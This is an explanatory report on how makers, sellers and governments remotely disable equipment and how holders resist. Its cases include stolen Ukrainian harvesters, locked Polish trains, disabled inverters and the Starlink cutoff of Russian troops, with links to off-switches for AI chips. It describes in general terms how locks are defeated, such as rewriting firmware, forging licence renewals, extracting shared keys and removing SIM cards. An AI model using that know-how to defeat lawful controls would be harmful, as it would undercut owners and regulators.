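# Remote control versus physical possession when equipment owners and holders conflict

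## Ownership, possession and the three forms of remote control

Remote control of equipment is the power to stop or limit a machine, or to deny it something it needs, without touching it. Makers, sellers, lenders and service providers have this power over many tractors, cars, phones, satellite terminals and household solar kits, and over much software. Some engineers and legislators want more of this power over artificial intelligence (AI) and the chips it runs on. The power matters most when the party that has the machine is in conflict with the party that has the controls.

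*Russians plunder $5M farm vehicles from Ukraine*, a May 2022 CNN report by Fylyppov and Lister, describes one such dispute. Russian troops emptied a John Deere dealership in the occupied city of Melitopol and hauled some of the combine harvesters more than 700 miles to Chechnya, where nobody could start them because someone had locked them remotely. The harvesters apparently ended up on a farm near Grozny, of no use to either the people who had taken them or the dealer, so it is unclear who won. The same question arises when a buyer moves an AI chip to a country where its maker is not allowed to sell it.

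### Owner, holder, controller

The owner of a machine has legal title to it, the holder has physical custody, and the controller can affect it from a distance. One party may fill two or all three of these roles.

In Melitopol the dealer owned the harvesters and the troops held them. According to the trade magazine Farm Equipment, the dealership disabled them itself, which would make it both owner and controller. Satellite internet usually divides the roles differently. Under Starlink's *Terms of Service* for the United States, a customer who buys the kit (an antenna, a router and a mount) gets title to it on delivery, and so both owns and holds it. However, Starlink only licenses the software inside, can revoke that licence, and may suspend the service without notice for several reasons, including a request from a government agency. A customer who rents the kit holds it while Starlink keeps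 the title, and Starlink can cut off the service in this case too.

Undisputed owners do not always control their equipment. Farmers own and hold their tractors, but Liu and Trendacosta (2026) write in *Farmers Are Getting Control Of Their Equipment Back* that for years John Deere made repair nearly impossible for anyone except itself and a few authorised shops. Owners sometimes hand over control on purpose. Gertler, Green and Wolfram (2021) describe in *Digital Collateral* how the company PayJoy lends cash to people who have finished paying for their phones, on condition that it can lock the phone if they fall behind on the loan.

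American commercial law has long let a lender with a claim on equipment respond to a default by taking the equipment away or by leaving it in place and disabling it, even though the lender does not own it. The reason, according to the official comment published with the District of Columbia's version of the rule (D.C. Council, 2000), is that removing heavy equipment from a plant and storing it can be impractical or too expensive. Connecticut's statute, reproduced by FindLaw, is stricter when the disabling is electronic. The debtor must have agreed to it separately, the lender must give fifteen days' notice, and the lender may not go ahead if it has reason to know that substantial harm to public health or safety will result. Control of a machine therefore does not always go with ownership, and even a thief can run a machine he has stolen.

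The government of a country that exports AI chips neither owns nor holds them, and it cannot control them remotely unless they contain a mechanism that responds from afar. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, point out that once chips leave the exporter's direct control, a buyer can resell them, transfer them or build them into larger clusters. American export rules bind foreign resellers too, but a legal claim on a chip does not stop it from computing. Much of the argument over AI hardware is about whether to give remote control to the exporting government, or to the manufacturer acting on its behalf.

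### Three ways to stop a machine from a distance

A kill switch is any mechanism that lets a controller stop equipment it does not hold. It can be a shutdown command or an expiring licence, which have opposite weaknesses. A controller with neither may still be able to cut off a service.

A **shutdown command** is a signal that stops a machine when the machine receives it. The machine needs a working receiver and a network within range, and the controller needs to know which machine to address. A holder who acts early enough can block the command by removing the antenna or parking the machine in a metal shed. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, rejects shutdown commands for AI chips because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to shielded, disconnected chips in unknown places.

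Disconnecting a machine doesn't help once it has received the lock command, so whoever had the harvesters near Grozny would presumably have gained nothing by removing the antennas. The holder then needs unlocking, which means defeating the lock without the controller's consent. That might involve rewriting the firmware, the low-level software that runs a device's basic functions, or replacing the locked electronics with a unit that never received the command. A firmware fix is hard to find but may then work on every machine of the same model. Replacement electronics have to be bought for each machine, from someone willing to sell them.

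Under an **expiring licence**, the machine runs only for a period that the controller has authorised, and it stops if no renewal arrives. Engineers also call this a dead-man's switch. In *What even is an AI kill switch?* (2026), Mark Nitzberg, who directs a centre for AI safety research at Berkeley, told Hall about a version for data-centre chips in which the system operates only if a message comes in every minute.

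Cheap solar kits already work like this, at a slower pace. The buyer pays an instalment by phone, receives a numeric code by text message and types it into the kit. Angaza's *How Secure Pay-As-You-Go Keycode Systems Operate* explains that a radio would cost too much in a product that retails for under $150, so the kit has to check the code without a server. EnAccess' *Setting up OpenPAYGO Tokens*, the documentation for a published version of the scheme, includes a short test in which one nine-digit code gives a day of use and another adds 29 days. Typing a used code again adds nothing, because every code contains a hidden count that must be higher than the last. Another code cuts the remaining 30 days to 7. The controller can issue it, but the holder has to type it in and would not do so during a dispute. In practice, whoever has the kit can use it until the time already granted runs out,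 so a longer licence also gives a thief longer use.

Shielding the machine from signals does not help the holder here, because the machine stops when renewals stop arriving. To keep using it without the controller, the holder must forge a renewal, tamper with the machine's record of the time left, or cut the check out of the circuit. How hard forgery is depends on where the secret key is kept. In the EnAccess scheme, the kit and the vendor's server use the same secret key, so anyone who extracts it from a kit can make codes for that kit, and for every other kit if the vendor carelessly used one key for all of them. Petrie's chip design avoids this by keeping only a public key on the chip, which can check licences but cannot create them. Expiring licences also affect honest holders, whose machines stop if the network goes down or the controller disappears. Petrie's remedy is to make each licence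 last for days and, in an emergency, to deliver renewals by hand on a storage device.

A **service cutoff** withdraws something the machine needs from outside, such as a network, updates, parts or cloud computing, and no signal has to reach the machine itself. Angaza compares this to mobile phones, whose value lies mostly in the network, so the operator guards access centrally and cares little about securing the handsets. A holder who has lost the service can't get it back by disconnecting the machine or taking it apart, and needs a substitute. The price of that substitute depends on how much of the machine's usefulness came from outside. A satellite terminal is nearly useless without its satellites, while a tractor whose maker withholds repair tools will plough until something breaks. A cutoff can also enforce a claim on a different machine. Gertler and colleagues mention TELMEX, a Mexican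 telephone company that sells computers on credit and uses the customer's internet connection as the security.

AI is easier to cut off when it runs on its developer's servers. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, told Hall that at a local level "you literally unplug a cable". Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, recount how a US export directive in June 2026 led Anthropic to disable its two most advanced models for every customer, because it could not quickly tell foreign users from domestic ones. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates the refusal of cloud access as deployable now, but notes that customers can move to providers in laxer countries and that the method does not cover computers on a customer's own premises.

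### What it means to prevail

Such a dispute can have four outcomes, sometimes more than one in turn: the machine stops, it stops but the holder gets it working again after a delay, the owner physically recovers it, or the controller concedes and lifts the restriction.

CNN reported that the harvesters stopped, but its account also included a report that the takers seemed to have found consultants in Russia who were trying to bypass the lock, and a remark that the machines would earn some money even as spare parts. The controller had denied the takers use of the harvesters, though it is unclear for how long, and the owner had got nothing back. Gertler and colleagues make the general point about lending. When a borrower defaults, ordinary collateral lets the lender recover something of value and makes the borrower lose something of value. A remote lock has only the second effect, so someone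 still has to collect the machine before the lender can recover its value.

Delay deserves more weight than it usually gets, because a controller may only need to make unlocking slow. If someone unlocks a harvester in November, it has already missed that year's harvest. AI chips lose value as faster ones appear, so a lock that holds for two years probably achieves much of what a permanent one would.

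Concession is easy to overlook because nothing happens to the machine. In July 2026 Liu and Trendacosta reported that John Deere was having to loosen its control over repairs, which they considered a major win for farmers. Controllers also have their own reasons to hold back. In Gertler and colleagues' model, a more effective lock is not always better, because each day of lockout harms the holder without benefiting anyone else, and a moderate degree of lockout can leave people best off overall. Vermeer doubts that an AI company with a working kill switch would have the incentive to use it, because shutting down a system would hurt the company's operations and competitive position.

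### The same roles in AI

An AI chip is a processor built for the large amount of arithmetic that AI models require. Nvidia's H100, a common reference point, has 80 billion transistors. A data centre is a building that houses such chips, often by the thousand, with the power, cooling and network connections they need. Whoever operates the building is the holder of the chips. A customer who rents computing time there has only an account, so a service cutoff affects that customer immediately.

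Model weights are the learned numbers that make up an AI model, and they are enough to run it on suitable hardware. Because they are a file, a person can copy them and have a working model while the original stays where it was. Recovering the weights, as a dealer might recover a harvester, therefore achieves little once copies exist. Any remote control must then act on the chips that run the copies.

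Remote attestation is a signed statement from a device that lets a distant party check the device's hardware and the software it is running. It does not stop anything by itself, but the distant party can use it to decide, for example, whether to renew a licence or send model weights. Nvidia already builds this capability into the H100.

### What each kind of evidence can show

An engineering design can show that known components would suffice for a mechanism and roughly what resources it would need. Petrie calculates, for example, that ten thousand small licence-checking circuits would take up less than 1% of a large AI chip. Such a calculation does not show how well a finished chip would withstand a determined attacker. Ansari grades twenty hardware mechanisms by readiness and puts off-switches built into chips in a tier for mechanisms without working prototypes.

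Researchers who defeat a protection on a real device in the laboratory show that it can be broken, and they often report what the equipment used in the attack cost. They do not show whether a holder could repeat the attack on thousands of machines in a working data centre. The absence of a published attack is also weak evidence that a protection is secure, because the most capable attackers seldom publish.

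Monitoring chips already abroad concerns what their holders do with them. Avellar and Grunewald distinguish three questions that people tend to conflate: where a chip is, who is using it, and for what. An inspector who matches serial numbers answers only the first question, and perhaps not even that. American prosecutors allege that three men linked to the server maker Super Micro set out dummy servers, with manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers, to stand in for real ones already shipped to China. One of the men allegedly posed as an assistant from the facility's local law firm during the inspection.

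Historical comparisons, such as seized aircraft or nuclear weapons left on another state's territory, are useful because the stakes were high and the outcomes are known. But there are few of them, and diplomacy, money and threats were also involved in each one, so it is hard to tell how much any lock contributed.

Most knowledge of actual disputes comes from case reports, which need the most careful reading. A case report can show that something is possible. If the account from Melitopol is right, a remote lock can leave an army with harvesters it cannot start. That account rests on one contact in the city, whom CNN did not name for safety reasons. The German broadcaster DW and Farm Equipment also carried the story, but both credited CNN's source, so all three reports depend on the same person. Reports of this kind also tend to end before the outcome is known, in this case whether the consultants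 succeeded.

A tally of published cases cannot yield a success rate for remote locks, because the cases are not a random sample and are biased in both directions by unknown amounts. A lock that strands stolen harvesters makes a good story, while a holder who unlocks a machine has every reason to keep quiet and a controller whose lock failed has little reason to publicise it. This makes locks look stronger than they are. However, routine lockouts over unpaid instalments also go unreported, and many of those probably work.

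Gertler and colleagues measured the effect of a remote lock in an experiment with Fenix International, a company in Uganda that sells solar kits on credit and can disable them remotely. Some existing customers received offers of a cash loan for school fees. One group's loan came with the lock, so the kit would stop working if they missed payments. Another group's loan had no lock. People in a third group accepted a loan with the lock and then learned that theirs would not have one, which let the researchers separate the effect of the lock from the effect of who was willing to sign up for it. A control group got no offer.

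Without the lock, borrowers repaid 62% on average. The lock raised that by 11 percentage points and the share of households that repaid in full by 19 points. About two thirds of the improvement in repayment came from the incentive to pay, and a third from riskier borrowers turning the loan down. *Digital Collateral* (Gertler, Green and Wolfram, 2024), the journal version of the study, also reports a gain of 49 points in the lender's rate of return, compared with 38 in the working paper.

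This is good evidence that remote control changes what holders do, and the random assignment removes the problem of publicity. But the holders were households with small debts. The typical household with a locked loan spent 50 of the first 200 days without the use of its kit, and could end the lockout at any time by making a payment. The sums were hardly worth hiring an engineer to bypass the lock. A holder with many harvesters worth $300,000 each can afford the engineer, and may have no payment to offer that the controller would accept.

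## Machines disabled by their makers or sellers

The troops who emptied the dealership in Melitopol seem to have looked for that engineer. The theft is the best-known case of a seller disabling machines held by an enemy, and hardly any others are like it. In the closest cases, the holder is the lawful owner, the maker denies having done anything, or nobody has ever used the switch.

### Harvesters from Melitopol

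The contact who spoke to Fylyppov and Lister said the theft took weeks. It began with two combine harvesters, a tractor and a seeder. Rival groups of Russian troops then kept returning, some in the morning and some in the evening, until they had taken 27 pieces of machinery worth nearly $5 million. Some of it went to a nearby village, and the rest travelled about 1,100 km to Chechnya. According to *Remote bricking of Ukrainian tractors raises agriculture security concerns* (2022), the dealership tracked the machines through their built-in GPS as far as the village of Zakhan Yurt.

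That trail helps to explain why the lock worked. A machine can report its position only over a working data connection, so the takers must have left that connection running for most of the journey, and a shutdown command could have reached the harvesters over it.

It is less clear who sent the command. *Remote bricking* attributes it to the dealership, but also quotes the writer and activist Cory Doctorow, who assumed that John Deere had done it. This matters because a power that every dealer has is easier to steal or misuse than one that only the manufacturer has. Reichenberger (2022), in *Russian Ag Equipment Theft Thwarted*, asked the major equipment makers about the condition of the stolen machines, but none had replied by the time the article appeared.

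Nearly all of this comes from the one unnamed contact, who was in Melitopol and knew only secondhand what happened on a farm in Chechnya. Retellings also made the story more definite. Reichenberger says all 27 pieces went to Chechnya, but the contact had said that some stayed near Melitopol. The contact's remark about machines that would not start was only about the harvesters.

DW found that the dealer, Agrotek-Invest, had posted about the thefts several times on Facebook, and that Väderstad, the Swedish maker of some of the stolen machines, had commented that someone had locked them remotely. Named companies have therefore reported both the theft and the locking, but the claim that the harvesters then failed to start near Grozny still depends on the contact.

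The harvesters were reportedly still idle on 1 May 2022. *Remote bricking* contained no later update at the end of that month, and nobody seems to have published one since. The lock can therefore be confirmed for some weeks at most, though it may have been permanent.

There is reason to suspect that the lock did not hold permanently. Deere restricted repairs with a milder lock, which let only technicians with authorised codes work on a machine's internal network. American farmers responded by buying cracked copies of Deere's software from Ukraine, including diagnostic programs and drivers. Their demand created a market in unlocking tools before Russian soldiers needed them. But the farmers wanted to repair machines they were otherwise able to use, and it is unclear whether the same tools could lift an anti-theft lock.

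Anyone who did get a harvester running would then have had trouble getting parts and repairs. John Deere suspended shipments to Russia after the invasion, and in November 2022 it did not renew its dealership contracts there. The takers would have had to use the grey market or strip some of the stolen machines to keep the others running. With 27 machines, they could probably have managed that for a few seasons.

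### The Polish trains

In Poland the engineers won, and they described their work in public. According to RailTarget, the trouble began in spring 2022. Lower Silesian Railways, a regional operator, had sent some of its Impuls trains for overhaul to SPS, an independent workshop, instead of to Newag, their manufacturer. The trains would not start afterwards. When SPS coupled a working train to a stranded one to tow it out of the way, the working train stopped too. Another Impuls stopped in much the same circumstances at a different workshop, in Szczecin.

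Soon more than half of the trains were out of service, and the operator had to change its timetable and find replacements. Newag said a "safety system" had blocked the trains, but none of the 20,000 pages of documentation SPS had from the manufacturer mentioned one. SPS was also paying a contractual penalty of several thousand złoty (roughly a thousand dollars) a day, so it signed a contract with Dragon Sector, a group of hackers known for their skill at analysing software.

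The engineers said the work took two months when they presented it at a conference in December 2023. Railway Supply reports that they said they had "managed to unlock the trains" and were confident that Newag had acted deliberately. The trains went back into service in August. The amount SPS paid is not public, but two months of penalties would have come to a few hundred thousand złoty, which gives an idea of what the job was worth to SPS and is not a large sum for a workshop with eleven trains to return.

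The engineers say they found a lock in the trains' software, not a remote command. According to the Polish news site Onet, whose investigation Rollingstock summarises, Impuls trains failed to start after maintenance by third parties or after travelling a million kilometres, and several stopped for no apparent reason after 21 November 2022. If this is right, somebody had written these conditions into the software before the trains left the factory or during later servicing, and the trains then stopped by themselves. This is closest to an expiring licence, since the lock needed no signal and would have worked even if the trains had been cut off from every network. But nobody could adjust the lock while the engineers were studying it.

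Newag denies all of this. 404 Media, which considered the evidence against the company ample, reported that Newag threatened to sue the engineers and demanded the immediate withdrawal of the repaired trains because they might now be unsafe. In a position paper, Newag (2025) argues that the engineers knowingly infringed its copyright, that it is not responsible for anomalies caused by their interference, and that their talks amount to instructions for attacking controllers that other manufacturers also use. The point about anomalies may apply to faults that appeared later, but it cannot explain the stoppages that led SPS to hire the engineers.

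Sources disagree about when the trains failed. Railway Technology reports that four trains failed before the operator sent them to SPS, while RailTarget reports that they failed at the workshop. The order matters because the suspicion rests partly on the trains having stopped after an outsider worked on them. Still, Poland's former minister for digitalisation confirmed the engineers' findings, and the country's antitrust and law enforcement authorities took up the case. It is about as well established as anything in these disputes that the trains stopped and that they ran again after the engineers worked on them, but whether Newag intended them to stop is a question for the courts.

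*Litigation over IT scandal involving Newag trains begins* (Krechetov and Savenkova, 2024) reports that Newag sued both SPS and Dragon Sector in Warsaw for defamation and gross copyright infringement, asking for €1.37 million. SPS prepared a counterclaim for an apology and for the cost of the idle trains. The holder got its trains back within months but was still fighting over them two years later. A lawsuit like this can make unlocking expensive for a company with a registered office in Poland, but it would not have deterred anyone near Grozny.

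### Inverters that stopped in their owners' homes

An inverter converts the direct current from solar panels into the alternating current that household appliances use. In November 2024 some homeowners found theirs switched off, with a message on the screen. Deye, the Chinese company that made them, sells under its own name and also supplies hardware and software to the American brand Sol-Ark. These homeowners had possession of their inverters, presumably owned them outright, and owed Deye nothing.

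The reason appears to have been a contract to which the homeowners were not a party. EG4 Electronics (2024) said in a joint statement with its partner Luxpowertek that the messages referred to exclusivity agreements. According to a consumer-rights wiki run by the Rossmann Group, Deye had an exclusive deal with a distributor and deliberately disabled inverters that were connected to the internet. Both accounts need some caution, because EG4 and Luxpowertek compete with Deye and their statement also advertised their own reliability, while anyone can contribute to the wiki.

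Reports disagree about which machines stopped. heise online's *Photovoltaics* describes them as Sol-Ark units. BornCity's *Deye deactivates solar inverters in USA, UK and Pakistan*, which dates the shutdown to 15 November, at first did the same, but a later correction says no Sol-Ark inverters were affected. The correction fits the message on the screens better. If Sol-Ark had the exclusive right to sell Deye's products in the United States, Deye would have had a reason to stop only the units that reached American homes by other routes.

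Deye told heise online that its own investigation had found that only "a few inverters" displayed a pop-up message. The dispute is over how many machines stopped and why. It is unclear from the available accounts how long the inverters stayed off, or whether Deye, a dealer or the owners restarted them. None of the accounts describes anyone unlocking one.

The shutdown seems to have required an internet connection, whether Deye sent a command to each inverter or the inverters stopped running after checking in with its servers. Owners who had never connected theirs were apparently safe, though they went without remote monitoring and updates. For the others, disconnecting afterwards would have been too late, as with the harvesters. The first complaints came from people who live off the grid, so some of them may have lost their main source of electricity.

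People without the maker's permission can also exploit this kind of connection. pv magazine's *AI-enabled hacks expose remote shutdown risk in microinverters* (2026) describes a since-patched flaw in another Chinese manufacturer's inverters that would have let outsiders switch off tens of thousands of them at once.

### Buses that nobody has stopped

Before any dispute arose, Ruter, which runs public transport in Oslo, wanted to know what the maker of its new buses could do to them. In 2025 it tested a new bus from the Chinese manufacturer Yutong alongside a three-year-old one from the Dutch company VDL. According to Sustainable Bus' *Yutong responds to cybersecurity allegations*, the trials took place at an isolated site in the mountains, where the testers could observe the buses without interference from other signals.

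VDL's bus could not receive software over the air, so someone had to plug in a cable to update it. Yutong's bus had a mobile connection, through a Romanian SIM card, that gave the manufacturer access to the control system for the battery and power supply. Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses* concludes that the manufacturer could therefore, in theory, stop the bus or make it unusable. The cameras, which had been another worry, were not connected to the internet on either bus.

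The words "in theory" matter because the testers found a path to the power system but did not establish that a bus would halt if Yutong used it. None of the accounts describes anyone sending a stop command. Fortune (2025) opened its report by writing that the test showed Yutong could turn the buses off, and quoted Ruter's more careful wording only afterwards. ScandAsia reported that the operator stressed it had no evidence that Yutong had used the path to stop a bus.

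Yutong replied that remote control was "technically impossible". It says that it updates a bus only with the operator's explicit approval, and that the updates concern comfort, the driver's interface and diagnostics, never the systems that control the vehicle. Both sides could be partly right, because Ruter was describing what the connection gives access to, and Yutong may have been describing what it uses the connection for. But they contradict each other on whether the connection reaches the power system. Ruter's account deserves more weight on that point, because Ruter had access to the bus and was not selling buses.

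In a dispute, the holder could easily cut the bus's remote connection. All of the bus's outside traffic passes through the one SIM card, and Bus-News reports that removing it breaks the connection immediately. Ruter would then have a bus much like the Dutch one, with updates by cable. Removing the card requires no hackers and costs almost nothing, but it has to happen before a command arrives, and a surprise shutdown of the whole fleet would leave no time for it. Ruter has responded by planning stricter security requirements for future purchases and asking the national authorities for help.

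### A truck in Chechnya

The claim that a Tesla Cybertruck was remotely disabled resembles the Melitopol case but has almost no evidence behind it. In August 2024 Ramzan Kadyrov, who rules Chechnya, posted a video of himself driving a Cybertruck with what looked like a machine gun on its roof. A month later he accused Elon Musk, who heads Tesla, of disabling it remotely (Fortune, 2024). Kadyrov said the truck was by then in use at the front in Ukraine, and Bloomberg's *Chechen Leader Kadyrov Says Musk Remotely Disabled Cybertruck* (2024) adds that he said it had performed well in combat until it was disabled.

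Kadyrov also said that the truck was a present from Musk. Musk called this a lie and, in a post quoted by the Kyiv Post, ridiculed the idea that he had given one to a Russian general. His denial did not address whether anyone at Tesla had switched the truck off. Tesla had not commented when Bloomberg reported the story.

Kadyrov's story should not count as an example of a working kill switch, because no one outside his circle appears to have examined the vehicle. From the outside, a truck disabled by its maker looks much like one that has broken down near the front, with a gun bolted to it and no authorised garage within reach. Kadyrov had good reason to prefer the first explanation, which was more flattering. If the story were true, the manufacturer would have remotely shut down a truck whose holder it did not recognise as a customer. Nothing is known of any attempt to unlock the truck or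 of how long it stood idle.

### Chipmaking machines in Taiwan

Nobody has disabled the most valuable machines in this group, the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines made only by the Dutch company ASML. They use extreme ultraviolet light to print the finest patterns on advanced chips. Each is about the size of a city bus and sells for more than €200 million. One of ASML's main customers is the Taiwanese company TSMC, the world's largest contract chipmaker, and American officials worry about what would happen to TSMC's machines if China invaded Taiwan.

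In May 2024 Bloomberg, in a story carried by the Bangkok Post, cited anonymous sources who said that ASML could remotely shut off its machines. According to TNW (2024), the sources also said that ASML had met the Dutch government and reassured it on the point. ASML declined to comment, but Evertiq ran the story under a headline that attributed the claim to ASML itself. TNW guessed that a kill switch was probably somewhere in the machines' millions of lines of code. The public evidence for the switch consists of what a few unnamed people told Bloomberg.

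ASML's shut-off would apparently come as part of a software update during the machines' regular maintenance. *ASML could brick Taiwan's chipmaking machines in case of uninvited guests* (2024) points out that it is unclear how ASML would disable equipment inside a factory in Taiwan. If the shut-off depends on an update, an occupier could avoid it by refusing updates, but would then also be refusing maintenance, without which the machines do not run for long.

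This is why the dependence on servicing may matter more than the switch. Evertiq's *ASML* argues that the machines need many technicians, who would be unlikely to stay through an invasion, and that the machines would stop working without them. A service cutoff would therefore disable the machines even if the anonymous sources were wrong about the switch. Engineers as good as those in Poland could perhaps remove a software restriction, but they would still need replacement parts and people who know how to fit them, and the only company that makes the machines would not be selling.

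A cutoff is slower than a switch, though, because a well-maintained machine would presumably go on making chips until something wore out or drifted out of adjustment. No one has published a figure for how long that takes. A switch would add little if it takes days, but could deny an occupier a good deal of production if it takes months. Neither a cutoff nor a switch would stop the occupier from taking a machine apart to learn how it works, which may matter more to a country that wants to build its own. The Dutch government does not allow ASML to sell these machines to China.

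### Why some locks held

SPS, in Poland, is the only holder shown to have beaten the lock, and it had almost everything in its favour. It had the trains in its workshop for as long as it needed, the daily penalties gave it a reason to pay for skilled people, and it could hire them openly. The people who took the harvesters also had possession, time and a good deal of money at stake. If consultants had started on the harvesters at the beginning of May 2022 and taken as long as Dragon Sector did, they would have finished in early July, in time for much of the wheat harvest. This is only a rough estimate, because the software was different and the consultants may have been less skilled, or there may not have been any.

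The size of the fleet also matters, since one workaround may apply to every machine of the same model. A workaround can also spread to other holders, as one did for a performance limit on Nvidia's graphics cards. SPS could divide its bill among eleven trains, but a homeowner with one dead inverter would do better to complain to the dealer or buy another brand. The Deye lock may have lasted because no single victim had enough to gain from breaking it.

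Isolating a machine from the network helped only holders who did it in advance. Inverters that had never been online kept working, and Yutong cannot reach a bus remotely without its SIM card, but the harvesters were still reporting their position when they got to Chechnya. Isolation would not have helped against locking conditions already stored in a train's software. A controller who expects the holder to be careful therefore has reason to prefer a lock that is already inside the machine, although the holder can study such a lock.

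These cases probably differ most in what the holder still needs once the lock is gone. SPS overhauls trains, and the dispute was about its ability to do so without Newag, so the trains went back to work once the software stopped blocking them. A stolen harvester would need parts from Deere, which has suspended shipments to Russia. That is a nuisance, but other owners of Deere machines there have presumably had to deal with it too. An occupier who bypassed a shutdown switch in an ultraviolet lithography machine would still need ASML.

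## Satellite services cut off in war

A lithography machine needs ASML only occasionally, but a Starlink terminal needs SpaceX, which runs the satellites, whenever it is in use. Satellite internet is therefore the clearest example of a service that can be cut off. In February 2026 SpaceX cut off Russian troops in Ukraine, who had reportedly been using thousands of terminals, and most of the terminals seem to have stopped working within days. SpaceX could not shut off service along the whole front because Ukrainian troops there depend on it too.

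### How Russian troops got their terminals

SpaceX does not sell Starlink in Russia and blocks the service there. According to Euromaidan Press' *Almost all Russian coordination relied on illicit Starlink* (2026), a terminal that did not work inside Russia started working as it approached the Ukrainian border. SpaceX was therefore already restricting service by location, but the Russian troops were in Ukraine, where it intended to provide service.

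Nordsint, an open-source investigation group, traced the supply of Starlink terminals to Russia through Russian product declarations, shipping labels and online shops. Terminals passed through intermediaries in places such as Dubai and Hong Kong and were sold on Russia's main online marketplaces, some with advice on camouflage. One shipment, sent from Dubai to Kyrgyzstan in May 2024, was listed on the waybill as routers and adapters but under the customs code for vehicle parts. The freight company told Nordsint that the code was a clerical error, that the terminals were meant for tourist facilities by a lake, and that it had never shipped Starlink equipment to Russia.

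The troops also needed subscriptions. Vendors activated the terminals through accounts in third countries, often in Europe. The accounts were in the names of front men, according to Kolomychenko's (2026) commentary for the Carnegie Endowment, *How Will the Loss of Starlink and Telegram Impact Russia's Military?* In SpaceX's records, a Russian unit's terminal would have looked much like one that a European customer had taken to Ukraine.

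Reports of Russian military use of Starlink date from 2024, but SpaceX did not act against it on this scale until Russian forces began putting terminals on attack drones. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russia's Quest to Intensify The Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign* (2026) describes these drones. The Molniya, a cheap drone made partly of plywood and foam, has an average range of about 30 km. A terminal on board let operators steer it in real time to targets up to 100 km behind the front, and Ukrainian jamming had little effect on the link. In January 2026, Molniyas with terminals attacked vehicles on a main supply road. Faster drones with terminals reached Kyiv.

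### Telling Russian terminals from Ukrainian ones

SpaceX can cut off a terminal without physical access to it. Its satellites carry traffic only for terminals the company accepts as customers, so it only has to change its own records. The Russian troops still had undamaged antennas, but could no longer connect to the satellites. Before February, the Ukrainian army had to find Russian terminals and destroy them one by one. A brigade spokesperson told Ukrainian media that this was no longer necessary.

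It was hard to decide which terminals to cut off. Location was a poor guide because the two armies face each other at close range and each flies drones over ground the other holds. Accounts were not much better. Ukrainian units also had unofficially activated terminals, so an irregular account did not prove that a Russian was using the terminal.

Ukraine and SpaceX dealt with this by drawing up a whitelist of friendly terminals and cutting off the rest. A list of enemy terminals would have left unidentified terminals working, whereas the whitelist cut them off. The choice of list therefore determined who would be harmed by missing information, and Ukraine accepted that some of its own people would be.

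SpaceX also shut down any terminal moving faster than 90 km/h, a rule that required no whitelist. The institute cites a Russian military blogger who said the BM-35, the drone that reached Kyiv, flies at 150 to 200 km/h and other Russian reconnaissance drones at 40 to 60 km/h. If those figures are right, the speed limit would have stopped the BM-35 but not the slower drones. Only the whitelist could deal with terminals on the ground.

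SpaceX imposed its restrictions on 1 February, and the Ukrainian government ruled the next day that only registered terminals could operate. On 5 February Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's defence minister, announced that the first listed terminals were working and that Russian ones were not. Russian troops reported mass disruption the same day.

### The burden on legitimate users

Ukraine's army has hundreds of thousands of terminals, according to Kolomychenko, and civilians and businesses have others. All users had to register or lose their connection. Soldiers registered through DELTA, a military communication system, and businesses through Diia, the government's online portal. In *Ukraine rolls out Starlink terminal verification to counter russian aerial terror*, Ukraine's Ministry of Defence promised soldiers that they would not have to give account details or transfer their personal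 terminals to their unit's books. Without this promise, many might have hesitated to register.

To register a terminal, civilians had to go in person to a government service centre with an identity document and a tax number. According to *Countering russian drones* (2026), by Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, anyone with more than one terminal had to bring them all. That rule made it harder for a collaborator to register a batch of terminals that were actually in Russian trenches. Someone registering a single terminal apparently needed only its identification numbers, not the terminal itself.

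The list went live before it was complete. *How to complete Starlink verification* (2026), from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, answers a user who had sent in the details the night before and was still offline. Terminals submitted by the end of 3 February were already on the list, and those submitted over the next two days were due to start working overnight. Users could not check whether a terminal was on the list. The Washington Times (2026) and bne IntelliNews' *Ukraine says Russian frontline activity drops after Starlink terminals blocked* (2026) both report that Serhii Beskrestnov, a military radio specialist advising Fedorov, acknowledged that Ukrainian units had lost service where they had not registered in time. Neither gives a number. Anyone who lost a connection on the front line then presumably faced the same dangers as the Russians did.

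Civilians were inconvenienced for longer. On 17 February, the government extended registration to post offices. The service centres had been hard to reach in some regions and had queues, according to Komersant Ukrainian's *War and satellite internet*. Users at post offices still needed the account number and the terminal's hardware identifiers (*Starlink verification is now available at Nova Poshta and Ukrposhta branches*).

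### What the cutoff did at the front

The strongest claims came from Ukrainian officials in the first week. Beskrestnov wrote that Russian command and control had "completely collapsed" and that assaults had halted in many areas. A General Staff source was more restrained, telling Interfax-Ukraine that there were fewer attacks in some parts of the front. In mid-February a spokesman for Ukraine's southern forces said that Russian troops were launching fewer drone strikes in the Zaporizhzhia direction, but more glide bombs. The officials were in a good position to observe the effects, but they also had reason to present the whitelist as a success while asking soldiers and civilians to put up with it.

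Independent analysts agreed that the cutoff had hurt Russia but were more cautious about how much. Three weeks later, the Institute for the Study of War, a think tank in Washington, concluded that it was already reducing Russia's ability to hit supply routes at long range but would probably not stop the strikes nearer the front. Much of its evidence came from the same Ukrainian officers. The institute itself observed that after 4 February, Rubikon, the Russian drone unit behind many of the January strikes, had stopped naming the places it hit. This could reflect a loss of range or greater care about secrecy. The institute also cited Russian military bloggers who complained of communication problems, which is better evidence because they were not trying to make Ukraine look good.

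The effect on territory is harder to establish. Between 11 and 15 February Ukraine retook 201 square kilometres, its fastest gain since June 2023, according to the news agency AFP's analysis of the institute's data. BSS's *Ukraine made fastest battlefield gain in 2.5 years last week* (2026) reports that Kyiv and military analysts had regarded only 72 of those square kilometres as under Russian control. Moscow's army had only claimed the other 129, so Ukraine may never have lost some of them. Gwara Media's *AFP says Ukraine made fasted gains since 2023 last week* (2026) quotes a soldier who was amused to read about the liberation of settlements that had been free for two months.

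The institute wrote only that the counterattacks were "likely leveraging" the Starlink block. RTÉ, the Irish broadcaster, noted that Russia still made net gains in the week ending 14 February.

Separate figures from the Ukrainian mapping project DeepState track how much land Russian forces took each week. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Moscow's territorial gains falter as world marks fourth anniversary of Russia's invasion* (2026) reports that they took 90 square kilometres in a week at the end of January, then 53, 28 and 21 in the following three. The decline fits the timing of the cutoff well, but Russian forces took even less, 14 square kilometres, in one week of March 2025, before the cutoff. Weekly figures vary too much for a three-week decline to show whether the cutoff slowed the Russian advance.

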